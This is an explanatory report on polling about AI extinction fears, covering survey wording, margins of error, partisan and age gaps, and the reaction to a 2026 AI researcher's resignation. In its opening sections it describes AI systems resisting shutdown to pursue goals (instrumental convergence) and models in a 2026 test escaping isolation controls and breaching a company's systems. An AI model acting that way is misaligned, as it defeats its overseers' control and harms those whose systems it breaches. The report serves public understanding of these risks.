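# Public Opinion on AI Extinction Risk: How Many People Fear It, Why They Feel Powerless, and What Moves Them to Contact Lawmakers

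## What do surveys about AI and human extinction measure?

AI extinction risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes the death of all humans. Discussion mostly concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks. The worry is decades older than today's AI systems. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would need to make. In 1983 Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, predicted that such machines would carry the world "far beyond our understanding". In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Klainerman (2026) retells this history to dispute it.

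The case for worry combines two claims. The first, recursive self-improvement, is that an AI good enough at AI research would design a better successor, which would design a better one still, faster than people can follow. The second concerns alignment, which Hall describes in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* as the problem of matching a model's behavior and apparent objectives to what humans want. A capable system with the wrong goal would tend to resist people who tried to stop it, even if nobody built it to be hostile, because almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that stays switched on and controls more resources. Researchers call this tendency instrumental convergence.

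Klainerman, also a mathematician, accepts that AI systems can already improve parts of their own machinery. AlphaEvolve, for example, proposes changes to algorithms, including some that developers use to train its underlying language model. But Klainerman doubts that such parts add up to a process that can keep itself going without people, and compares the problem to one in biology. Biologists can make many components of a cell but cannot assemble a living one, because reactions that work in isolation may fail together. Training also needs an objective, and Klainerman asks what objective could have led from Newton's mechanics to general relativity. These objections seem to count mainly against runaway self-improvement, and less against dangers that need only continued progress under human direction, such as systems that can break into most computers.

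Real break-ins divide people along similar lines. In July 2026, OpenAI models in a cybersecurity test got around the controls that isolated them and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, an AI start-up. Some researchers saw this as an early sign of catastrophe. Artem Dinaburg, of the security company Trail of Bits, told Hall that the incidents so far have "generally been security incidents" and that better security practice may be the more attainable place to start. He acknowledged that alignment looks much harder than his own work.

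Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that their answers fell into two groups. Experts who see AI as a controllable tool tend to think that people overstate catastrophic risks and can always turn off a misbehaving system. The others expect advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation. The first group knew less about safety research, and 63% of all respondents had at most heard of instrumental convergence. Field infers that explaining the concepts would help. It might, but people who already worry are also more likely to read the literature, and only about a tenth of the 1,090 people Field emailed replied. There is also no body of data that settles the disagreement. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that evidence on AI's risks is slow to emerge and difficult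 to assess.

### From a one-sentence statement to a viral resignation

The risk of human extinction from AI entered mainstream politics on May 30, 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling on the world to give the danger of extinction from AI the same kind of priority as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but no leader from Meta.

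The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) cited a recent poll in which 61% of Americans believed that AI threatens humanity's future. The poll does not quite match the statement, because the signatories made a claim about how the world should rank a danger, while the poll was about whether people believe there is a threat. A threat to "humanity's future" could also be something well short of everyone dying.

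Most of the warnings that followed reached only the industry's own audience. Jan Leike's post about leaving OpenAI over safety in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's departure from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Coxon added that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post passed 170 million views within days, according to Klainerman.

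Coxon's complaint was narrower than the headlines. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon said that safety work at the two companies is real but inadequate to the pressure on it, that researchers carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop, and that private companies should not be making this decision alone. Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that Coxon also had a nearer danger in mind, systems that can "hack anything" and acquire real power and resources.

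Colleagues who had not resigned agreed publicly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10% and wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that more senior employees are generally more concerned. Critics reply that AI companies talk up the danger to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that favors them, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). That charge is harder to apply to Coxon, who left two months before any equity would have vested, according to Constantin's *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (2026). A senior Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop". Members of Congress from both parties called for new rules, according to Geo News' *US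 lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026).

Lichtenberg points to timing to explain why this resignation drew so much attention when earlier ones had not, since American opinion had turned against new data centers in February and March 2026. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, similarly thinks that a year of rising stakes had made people more receptive to a warning that others had already given. Lichtenberg also raises the possibility of an availability cascade, in which a claim comes to seem plausible because people keep meeting it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of the audience is not evidence for or against the warning, and a view count does not show what viewers believed. September 2026 is still a dividing line for comparing polls, because respondents after it were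 much more likely to have heard the extinction argument from someone who builds AI.

### Concern, perceived likelihood and priority

*What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, stresses that what people think about AI, how they feel about it and what they do are separate matters. The great majority of the survey questions in its database are about what people think. On extinction, pollsters measure three things that news reports often conflate.

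*Concern* is how worried people are. A typical question would be "How worried are you that AI will cause the end of the human race?", with answers from "very" to "not at all".

*Perceived likelihood* is how probable people think the outcome is. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes a question from a large 2023 survey of AI researchers: "What probability do you put on future AI advances causing human extinction", or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the species. The median answer was 5%, but a minority of very high answers pulled the mean up to 16.2%.

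*Priority*, which political scientists call salience, is how people rank the danger against other issues. Gallup has long asked Americans, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Respondents answer in their own words.

A person can give different answers to the three questions without being confused. Someone who thinks extinction has a 5% chance may be very worried because the loss would be total, while someone who thinks it is likely but centuries away may not worry. In Field's survey of experts, for example, about 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

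Answers to likelihood questions also depend on which outcome the question names. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports forecasts that a panel of AI experts made in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. For a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by 2050, the median was 5% if AI progresses rapidly and 1% if it progresses slowly. Neither outcome is extinction, though a headline could call either one an AI disaster. Such figures, like Hubinger's 10%, are personal judgments about unprecedented events, so no one can check them against past cases.

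### How a poll is made

A poll estimates what a whole population thinks from the answers of a few hundred or a few thousand people. In a *probability sample*, the pollster draws people at random, often from a list of nearly all home addresses, so that each person has a known chance of selection. An *opt-in panel* is a pool of volunteers who take online surveys. Opt-in panels are common in polling on AI because they are cheaper and faster, but nobody knows a given person's chance of joining one.

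Pollsters then correct the mix of respondents by *weighting*. Suppose graduates make up 50% of a sample but 40% of the population. Each graduate's answer counts 0.8 times and everyone else's 1.2 times. If 30% of the graduates and 50% of the others say they are worried, the raw result is 40% and the weighted result is 42%. Pollsters can weight only by traits they have measured and have population figures for, such as age, sex and education. An unmeasured trait that affects the answers, such as how much people like thinking about technology, can still skew the result.

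The choice of respondents can greatly affect the results. In an extreme case, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* asked the audience at the Harvard event, before it began, nearly the same likelihood question that AI researchers answered in 2023, and the audience's mean answer was 50.5%. People who choose to attend such an event are hardly typical. Part of the gap between the audience and the researchers may also come from slightly different wording, a different answer format and more than two years of AI progress.

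Even a perfect random sample will differ from the population by luck. The *margin of error* describes that luck. For a share p among n respondents, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

With 1,000 respondents and a result of 50%, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25 / 1,000), or about 3.1 percentage points. If the pollster drew many such samples and asked the same question, about 95 in 100 of the results would fall within 3.1 points of the true share. For a result of 10%, the margin is 1.9 points. For results near 50%, it is 6.2 points in a subgroup of 250 people and about 4.4 points for the change between two polls of 1,000, so a three-point rise in fear from one poll to the next may be due to chance differences between the samples. Weighting usually widens the margin somewhat. The formula assumes random selection, so it has no strict basis for an opt-in panel. Pollsters who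 publish a margin for such a panel are relying on their weights to make the volunteers behave like a random sample.

The margin of error is calculated only from the share of people who gave an answer (p) and the sample size (n), so it doesn't account for how the question was worded. If one phrasing draws ten points more agreement than another, a larger sample won't remove the difference. A poll of 100,000 people would still produce the inflated figure, with a margin of 0.3 points. Dreksler, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, warn that simple differences in terminology, or in the time span a question mentions, can produce vastly different answers. They also knew of no comprehensive, long-running tracker of American attitudes to AI, so readers have to compare polls that differ in sample, wording and date.

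### Political efficacy, and the steps from fear to law

Worrying about AI is different from believing that one can do something about it. Political scientists use the term *political efficacy* for a person's belief that they can understand and influence politics. They have measured it since the 1950s, notably in the American National Election Studies, a long series of surveys of US voters.

- *Internal efficacy* is the belief that one is able to take part in politics competently. A standard item invites people to agree or disagree that "I consider myself well qualified to participate in politics."
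- *External efficacy* is the belief that government responds to people like oneself. The classic item is "People like me don't have any say about what the government does", where disagreement counts as high efficacy.
- *Collective efficacy* is the belief that people acting together can bring about a result. It has no item as settled as the other two, but researchers commonly ask whether respondents agree that together they can change a given situation.

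A retired civil servant who knows how to write to a senator but expects only a form letter back may score high on the first and low on the second. The standard items also concern government in general. Companies decide much of what happens with AI, which was part of Coxon's complaint, so a person could feel well represented in Washington and still feel powerless over AI.

For fear of extinction to change a law through public pressure, several things have to happen. People must believe that AI could kill everyone, worry about it, and rank that worry high enough against issues like housing costs or health care to spend time on it. They must also feel they have some influence and then act, for instance by calling their representative, and the lawmaker has to do something different as a result. Polls can measure belief, concern, priority and sense of influence. On action, they mostly record what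 people say they have done or intend to do, which tends to exceed what they actually do. Evidence on whether lawmakers respond has to come from the lawmakers' behavior. Not everyone takes these steps in order. Some people write to Congress because a friend asked them to, without ever having ranked AI above other issues.

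## How many people think AI could end humanity, and who are they?

Depending on the question, roughly a quarter to three quarters of Americans fear or expect that AI could end humanity. The highest figure comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, released on September 30, 2026. In that poll, 73% of adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned). Another 14% were not so concerned, and 11% were not concerned at all.

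Two weeks earlier, news sites had been quoting a different figure, 63%, from an online poll that Public First, a London company, ran for *Politico* between September 13 and 15. Of the 2,064 adults polled, 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk "significant" and 26% called it moderate, which adds up to 63%, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Another 22% saw a very small risk or none, according to Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026).

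That title and Common Dreams' headline, *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), don't quite match the poll question, which asked about perceived likelihood rather than fear. Counting only people who answered "significant" or higher would have lowered the figure to 37%. It is also hard to know what the 17% meant, because a person can be almost certain that AI *could* destroy humanity without expecting it to.

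A third September poll, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), found that most Americans worry AI models will act on their own to harm people. Harm covers much more than extinction, so this result is only loosely comparable with the others.

Polls from before September mostly have lower figures. In an October 2025 Yahoo/YouGov poll, 53% of Americans thought AI was likely to destroy humanity. At the start of April, 45% were very or somewhat concerned about this (YouGov, 2026). In a poll of registered voters by The Argument, an online magazine, in late May and early June 2026, only about a quarter called extinction from AI likely. Quotation marks in the table show a question's exact words, and the other entries are paraphrases.

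| When | Pollster | Who answered | What the question was about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released Sept. 30, 2026 | Quinnipiac University Poll | US adults | Concern that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 73% concerned (38% very, 35% somewhat) |
| Released Sept. 18, 2026 | CBS News | Americans | Worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most |
| Sept. 13–15, 2026 | Public First for *Politico* | 2,064 US adults | Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate (17% "almost certain", 20% "significant", 26% moderate) |
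| March 31–April 2, 2026 | YouGov | 1,099 US adult citizens | Concern that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | 45% concerned (18% very, 27% somewhat) |
| October 2025 | Yahoo/YouGov | Americans | Likelihood that AI will destroy humanity | 53% likely |

Some of the spread comes from the wording of the questions, because it is easier to agree that AI could threaten human survival than that it will end the human race. People also seem to say readily that they are "somewhat concerned". In April 2023 YouGov asked Americans about nine possible causes of human extinction. Two thirds were at least somewhat concerned about nuclear weapons, and as many about world war, compared with 53% for a pandemic, 52% for climate change and 46% for AI. A quarter were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion, and one in ten about all nine causes.

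The people who say they are "somewhat concerned" about extinction probably include many who merely won't rule it out. The share who are *very* concerned, which was 18% in YouGov's April 2026 survey, is likely a better guide to how many people have the danger on their minds. The survey also asked about fifteen other possible harms from AI, and more people were very concerned about each of them than about extinction. Those shares ranged from 37% for the reinforcement of society's biases to 63% for misleading deepfakes.

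### Bad people with AI, or AI on its own?

People who worry that AI threatens human survival may not be thinking of the danger that alignment researchers describe, a system that escapes its makers' control. When Quinnipiac asked people which concerned them more, 52% chose AI in the hands of humans who want to harm humanity, and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing harm. Another 12% gave no opinion, and 2% volunteered that neither would harm humanity.

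Even if all of the 33% who put autonomous AI first were also among the 73% concerned about human survival, another 40% of adults would be concerned about survival without putting autonomous AI first. Some of them may have been picturing a terrorist using AI to design a virus, which could in principle also kill everyone. Others may have been thinking of fraud or war, since "harm to humanity" is vague.

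The question also made people who fear both dangers pick one, so the 52% doesn't show how many people dismiss autonomous AI. When YouGov let people rate harms separately in April 2026, the order was rather different, with 57% very concerned about a decline of human oversight in decision-making and 44% about the creation of harmful weapons. Losing oversight could mean an AI takeover, but it could just as well mean a program rejecting mortgage applications. People seem to care about who is in control, even if rogue AI agents are not most people's main fear.

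### YouGov's question, from 2023 to 2026

YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) first asked 20,810 adults in April 2023 how concerned they were that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth." YouGov has repeated the question at least eight times since, making it the best record of whether fear of extinction from AI has grown.

| When | Who answered | Very or somewhat concerned |
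|---|---|---|
| April 3, 2023 (YouGov) | 20,810 adults | 46% |
| April 7–11, 2023 (YouGov) | 1,000 adult citizens | 46% |
| November 20, 2023 (YouGov) | 1,989 adults | 43% |
| Early 2024 (YouGov) | US adults | 39% |
| Nov. 27–Dec. 3, 2024 (YouGov) | 1,110 adults | 36% |
| March 2025 (YouGov) | US adults | 37% |
| June 27–30, 2025 (YouGov) | 1,112 adult citizens | 43% |
| March 31–April 2, 2026 (YouGov) | 1,099 adult citizens | 45% |

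Concern fell a little in late 2023 and more in 2024, but by April 2026 it was back at its April 2023 level. The rise since December 2024 was fast, but it only reversed the earlier decline.

The fall from 46% to 36% and the recovery to 45% are both much too large to be chance, but changes from one survey to the next are less certain. YouGov gives a margin of error of 3.8 points for its April 2026 survey of 1,099 people. That is larger than the 3.0 points the simple formula gives, because the weights made some people's answers count nearly a hundred times as much as others'. With margins like that, two surveys of about 1,100 people need to differ by more than five points before the change means much, and the six-point rise between March and June 2025 is only just large enough.

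The waves are not fully comparable either. The first survey had three questions, and the first two could have primed people to worry before they reached the one about concern. One asked whether AI would overtake human intelligence. The other asked about a pause in AI development and mentioned fears of "profound risks to society and humanity". After criticism on social media and in the press, YouGov ran a second survey within days. It added eight other causes of extinction, moved the pause question later, and asked how likely AI was to end humanity before asking about concern. The one in ten people who answered "impossible" were not asked about concern. The result was again 46%, which is decent evidence that the earlier questions had made little difference.

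Later waves put the question inside long surveys about AI. In April 2026 it came last of the thirty questions that YouGov released, after others on deepfakes, lost jobs and the use of deadly force. Thinking about these dangers first might well raise concern, though the 2023 rerun suggests that question order matters less here than expected. YouGov also surveyed all adults in some waves and only citizens in others, and it began to weight results by how people voted in 2024. These differences don't look large enough to explain a ten-point fall and then a nine-point rise.

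The share of people who are unsure rose from 13% in the first survey to 18% in April 2026. Concern barely changed even when the undecided are left out. Among people who gave an opinion, 53% were concerned in April 2023 and 54% in April 2026.

It is unclear why concern dipped. The first survey came shortly after more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on some AI development, and the alarm may have worn off when nothing terrible happened. If so, only alarm about extinction wore off, because general unease about AI stayed level during the year in which fear of extinction fell. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. The share who were more concerned than excited jumped from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and has hardly moved since (51% in 2024,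 50% in 2025 and 52% in June 2026).

The recovery came mostly in the first half of 2025, and in YouGov's surveys it coincided with a more negative view of AI in general. According to YouGov (2025), the share who expected AI to have negative effects on society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025. It was still 46% the following April. Pew found no such rise, perhaps because it lets people answer that they are equally concerned and excited, and more than a third do.

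### Did the September 2026 warnings change minds?

Within days of Coxon's resignation on September 8, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for AI companies to slow down together. The *Politico* poll began about a day later. All the large figures in the first table come from polls taken after the resignation and the essay. The 28-point difference between YouGov's 45% in April and Quinnipiac's 73% in September does not by itself show that fear rose by that much in five months.

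That comparison doesn't work. In August 2023, three years before Coxon resigned, 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans already believed that AI could someday pose a threat to the existence of the human race, according to WIOD's *Poll* (2023), a radio station's report on a YouGov survey of registered voters. YouGov asked about belief and Quinnipiac about concern, so the two results are not a time series, but the earlier result makes it hard to read the 73% as proof of a surge.

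Quinnipiac asked one question both before and after the warnings. In its September poll, 53% of Americans expected AI to make their own daily lives worse on balance, and 34% expected the opposite. Quinnipiac describes this as little changed from its March 30 poll. The warnings evidently did not change what most people expect AI to do to their own lives. The answers don't show whether views on extinction changed, because few people would count extinction as part of daily life.

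There are some signs of a real increase. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports on a survey it ran with *The Economist* on September 18–21. YouGov also repeated its extinction question in September. *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned, compared with 52% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans in April. Liberals and Democrats overlap but are not the same group, so this comparison is rough. On its face, concern rose nine points on the left and did not rise on the right.

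Averaging the 61% and the 44% wouldn't give a national figure either, because people in the middle don't necessarily have middling views. In April only 38% of independents were concerned, a lower share than in either party, and 22% were unsure. The most reasonable guess seems to be that concern had already recovered by the spring and that the warnings then raised it further, but by much less than 28 points.

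Many Americans were willing to take AI leaders' warnings seriously. In the *Politico* poll, about half thought that leaders who say the technology could kill humanity believe it themselves, while 26% thought such statements were marketing. Yet 74% in Quinnipiac's poll had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

### A political gap that opened on one side

Liberals and conservatives were about equally concerned about AI ending humanity in 2023, at 42% and 45% according to YouGov. A gap has since opened, almost entirely because liberals became more concerned. By September 2026 the liberal figure had risen 19 points to 61%, while the conservative figure had moved by one point.

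The size of the partisan gap depends on the question. In the *Politico* poll, 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60% of Donald Trump's. Landymore adds that the 17% who were "almost certain" were split evenly between the two groups. The gap was larger in the *Economist*/YouGov survey, where 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious", but that question covered risks of every kind. A YouGov survey from February and March 2026 found that 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned about "a technology", not necessarily AI, ending the human race.

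It is less clear when the gap opened. Clearer Thinking studied Americans' worries about AI in October 2025 and found that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern. In YouGov's April 2026 survey, the two parties were four points apart, well within the margin of error for groups of that size. If party and ideology are rough substitutes for each other, most of the widening would have happened in the summer of 2026 or in September itself.

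People may be following their party's leaders. President Trump has played down fears about AI and dismissed warnings about existential risk. If conservatives were taking their cue from him, one would expect their concern to have dropped, but it has stayed the same. His position could still have kept their concern from rising along with liberals'. Alternatively, liberals may have become more afraid because they don't trust the Trump administration to handle a dangerous technology, which would fit with concern rising again in the first half of 2025. These polls aren't enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

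Despite the gap, three in five Trump voters see at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, so campaigners have plenty of people to talk to in Republican districts. The two parties' voters differ more over what to do. Harris voters favored pausing development over continuing it by 58% to 28%, while Trump voters favored a pause by 44% to 40%.

### Age, sex and education

YouGov's April 2026 survey is the most recent with a full breakdown. The figures below combine "very" with "somewhat" concerned, and "not very" with "not at all" concerned.

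| Group | Very concerned | Concerned in all | Not concerned | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 16% | 45% | 40% | 16% |
| Women | 20% | 46% | 35% | 20% |
| Aged 18–29 | 15% | 43% | 35% | 22% |
| Aged 30–44 | 18% | 43% | 38% | 19% |
| Aged 45–64 | 19% | 48% | 36% | 16% |
| Aged 65 and over | 17% | 44% | 41% | 15% |
| No college degree | 20% | 46% | 32% | 22% |
| College degree | 14% | 43% | 48% | 10% |

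The figures in the "concerned in all" column are similar across groups, surprisingly even across age groups. In April 2023, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, but only 30% of people aged 65 and over were. Young people were also gloomier about humanity's prospects generally at that time, and 30% of them thought it at least somewhat likely that the human race would end within ten years, compared with 13% of the oldest group. By the 2026 survey, the age gap in concern about AI had disappeared. That survey included only 282 people under 30 and 209 aged 65 and over, so each figure could be off by eight or nine points, but errors of that size don't explain the loss of a 30-point gap.

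The gap between young and old has also narrowed on general concern about AI in daily life, but in this case because the young have become more worried. In Pew Research Center's *Young adults’ worry over AI continues to climb* (2026), the share of under-30s who are more concerned than excited about AI rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026, while the share among people 65 and over went from 61% to 59%. If YouGov's figures are right, young Americans have meanwhile become less worried that AI will kill everyone. Perhaps they are now more concerned about nearer problems, such as finding a job, but these surveys didn't ask why people's views had changed.

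People with and without a degree are only three points apart on concern, but graduates are much more likely to say they are *not* concerned (48% against 32%), and people without a degree are more than twice as likely to be unsure. Among those who gave an opinion, 59% of people without a degree were concerned, compared with 47% of graduates. Income follows a similar pattern. In households earning under $50,000, 49% were concerned and 32% were not, while in those earning $100,000 or more, 43% were concerned and 46% were not.

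Black and Hispanic respondents were also more likely than white respondents to be very concerned (25% and 27%, against 14%). The Black and Hispanic groups had only around 150 people each, so the exact figures are unreliable, but a difference that large is probably real.

### Do people who know AI better worry more?

In the surveys that have measured both, people more familiar with AI are more likely to fear that it will end humanity. In April 2023, YouGov found that 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. In the late 2024 survey, the national figure was 36%, but 49% among people who said they knew a great deal about AI, according to MarketingProfs.

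Both results call for caution. In 2023 young people were far more worried than old people. They probably also used AI more, in which case the comparison between users and non-users is partly a comparison between age groups. The second result relies on people's untested ratings of their own knowledge. Only 12% of Americans put themselves in the top category, or about 130 people in a survey of that size, so the 13-point gap is barely outside the margin of error.

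People who have worked in the technology industry seem about as worried about human extinction as everyone else. In YouGov's survey from early 2026, 43% of them were concerned that a technology would end the human race, compared with 41% of other people. They were also somewhat more likely to say they were not concerned (51% against 45%), because fewer of them were undecided. These results may not reflect what AI researchers think about AI, since most people who have worked in technology have never trained a model and the question also covered other technologies.

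Demographics predict very little about how concerned people are about AI. Clearer Thinking combined the usual demographic factors in one statistical model, which explained 8% of the variation in concern. Women and more spiritual people were slightly more concerned, and no other factor had a notable effect. The model covered a wide range of worries about AI, of which extinction was at most one, but its results fit the YouGov breakdown well. A campaign would have little success finding people who fear AI extinction by targeting voters by age and sex.

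### Britain, Europe and Asia

The closest comparison to the American figure comes from Britain. In a YouGov online survey of 1,287 UK adults, 75% were concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity (29% very concerned and 45% somewhat concerned), while 20% were not very or not at all concerned. The 75% is close to the 73% Quinnipiac found in the United States with a similarly loose question. Fewer Britons than Americans were "very" concerned, but the American poll came right after the September warnings.

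Other British surveys cover AI in general. King's College London (2026) surveyed 2,000 people aged 16 and over in April and found that 41% were afraid of AI, 48% would rather avoid AI-based technologies, and 24% considered AI positive for humanity. In September, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* described growing worry in the week of the warnings, so Britain may have moved in the same direction as the American left.

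No EU-wide survey seems to ask YouGov's question or a similar one. The closest result comes from the Netherlands, from a very different question that asked people to name possible causes of human extinction in their own words. About 11% of Dutch respondents and 7% of Americans mentioned AI in that earlier survey, according to a summary by Rethink Priorities, a research organization. This gives no sign that the Dutch were less worried about AI than Americans.

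Polling on extinction risk is just as scarce in Asia, where the closest substitute is general concern about AI. In the spring of 2025, Pew asked people in 25 countries whether they were more concerned or more excited about AI in daily life. Half of Americans and half of Italians were more concerned than excited, compared with 16% of South Koreans. This doesn't establish that South Koreans worry less about extinction, because general concern and extinction concern don't always move together. In the United States, Pew's measure of general concern moved by one point between 2023 and 2024, during a ten-point decline in YouGov's measure of extinction concern. Dreksler and colleagues caution against generalizing from their review of public opinion on AI to other parts of the world, and there is hardly any polling on extinction outside the United States and Britain.

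## Why do polls on the same fear give such different numbers?

In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters called human extinction from AI likely. In an October 2025 Yahoo/YouGov poll, 53% of adults thought AI was likely to destroy humanity, and in September 2026 Quinnipiac found 73% concerned about a threat to human survival. The polls' different dates and samples must explain some of the spread, but the pollsters also asked different questions, which alone could produce a gap this wide.

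Take 100 invented people with fixed beliefs, all of whom call an event "likely" if they give it at least a one-in-four chance.

| People | What they believe | Is AI likely to cause human extinction within 50 years? | Is AI likely to destroy humanity one day? | Are you concerned that AI could threaten human survival? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 30% chance that AI kills everyone within 50 years | Yes | Yes | Yes |
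| 16 | 30% chance that AI kills everyone, but only centuries from now | No | Yes | Yes |
| 10 | AI won't kill everyone, but there is a 30% chance that it wrecks civilization | No | Yes | Yes |
| 20 | 2% chance that AI kills everyone, which troubles them | No | No | Yes |
| 27 | 2% chance that AI kills everyone, which doesn't trouble them | No | No | No |
| **100** | **Total answering yes** | **27** | **53** | **73** |

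This illustration uses invented questions and group sizes worked backward from the three published figures. Real respondents surely divide in messier ways. The last two groups agree on the probability but answer the third question differently because it is about how they feel.

### What YouGov changed in April 2023

After complaints that its first extinction survey had led people toward worry, YouGov ran a second version. This one opened by asking about humanity ending from any cause within the next 10, 100, 1,000 or one million years. It listed AI among nine threats and let people call each one impossible. It also dropped a question about whether AI would overtake human intelligence, and left the open letter about "profound risks" until after the questions on extinction. Concern about AI barely changed, with 18% very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned, compared with 19% and 27% in the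 first survey. Conjointly, another polling company, asked the same question and got similar results.

This is less reassuring than it looks. The 10% who called extinction from AI impossible would presumably have said they were "not at all concerned" in the first survey, so letting them call it impossible could hardly have changed the total who were concerned. YouGov also made all the changes at once, so their effects may have offset each other. Moving the alarming letter may have lowered concern while a list of nine ways humanity could die out raised it.

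The new survey did find one clear wording effect. 43% of people were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race in general, but 66% were when asked a little later about nuclear weapons causing it. Taken literally, these answers are inconsistent, because anyone worried that nuclear weapons will end humanity is worried that humanity will end. YouGov calls this an example of the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a specific event to be more probable than a broader one that includes it. Naming a cause seems to raise reported concern by helping people imagine the outcome. Any poll that names AI probably finds somewhat more concern for the same reason.

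YouGov randomly assigned each respondent to one of three wordings of the pause question. Support was 57% with no arguments, 61% with a mention of the technology leaders' open letter, and 60% with the letter and a reply from its critics. YouGov concluded that wording had little effect. But with only about 330 people per version, a gap of up to seven points between two versions could plausibly be due to chance, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. In the first survey, the version with the letter had received 69% support. Support for the same wording was eight points lower a week or so later, when it appeared in a different place in a different survey. That drop is larger than any gap between the three wordings.

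Rethink Priorities asked about the pause later that month. Its question mentioned technology leaders on both sides and offered a neutral option. Of those asked, 51% supported the pause and 20% were neutral.

### Rating a danger and ranking it

When a poll asks how concerned people are about each threat, they can say they worry about all of them. In the 2023 YouGov survey, a quarter of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion ending humanity. When YouGov later asked people to choose the most likely causes of extinction, 2% chose aliens.

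AI's numbers also fall when people have to choose between it and other threats, though not as far. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities asked Americans to pick the single most likely cause of human extinction from a short list. It estimated that 4% of adults would choose AI, compared with 42% for nuclear war and 8% for a pandemic. AI ranked last among the specific threats on the list, behind asteroids.

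The newer American figure is higher. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of 1,128 adult citizens that August, 16% named "robots / artificial intelligence" among up to three likely causes of human extinction. AI came fifth, after nuclear war (55%), climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%) and an asteroid (22%). Respondents could pick three causes instead of the one allowed in 2023, so the results don't show that fear of AI rose fourfold. Two months earlier, YouGov had found 43% of Americans concerned about AI ending the human race. The two results are compatible, since a person can worry about AI and still think three other things are more likely to kill everyone.

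An open-ended question lets people name the causes of extinction themselves, without prompting them to think of AI. Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) asked 1,452 adults to list the three things they thought most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. A language model sorted the answers into categories, and researchers checked its work. An estimated 9% of British adults would mention AI, compared with 58% for climate change and 42% for nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction.

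When YouGov gave Britons a list in 2023, 17% picked AI. Lists don't raise every figure, though. Rethink Priorities points out that climate change got 38% on YouGov's list and 58% unprompted. AI was named less often in the open question even though people gave more answers. Most filled all three blanks, while YouGov's respondents seem to have ticked about two boxes each. Rethink Priorities suggests that AI may not come to mind until someone mentions it, or that people may think of it but feel silly writing it down, and can't choose between the two explanations. Its survey is more than two years old, and AI may well come to mind more readily after September 2026.

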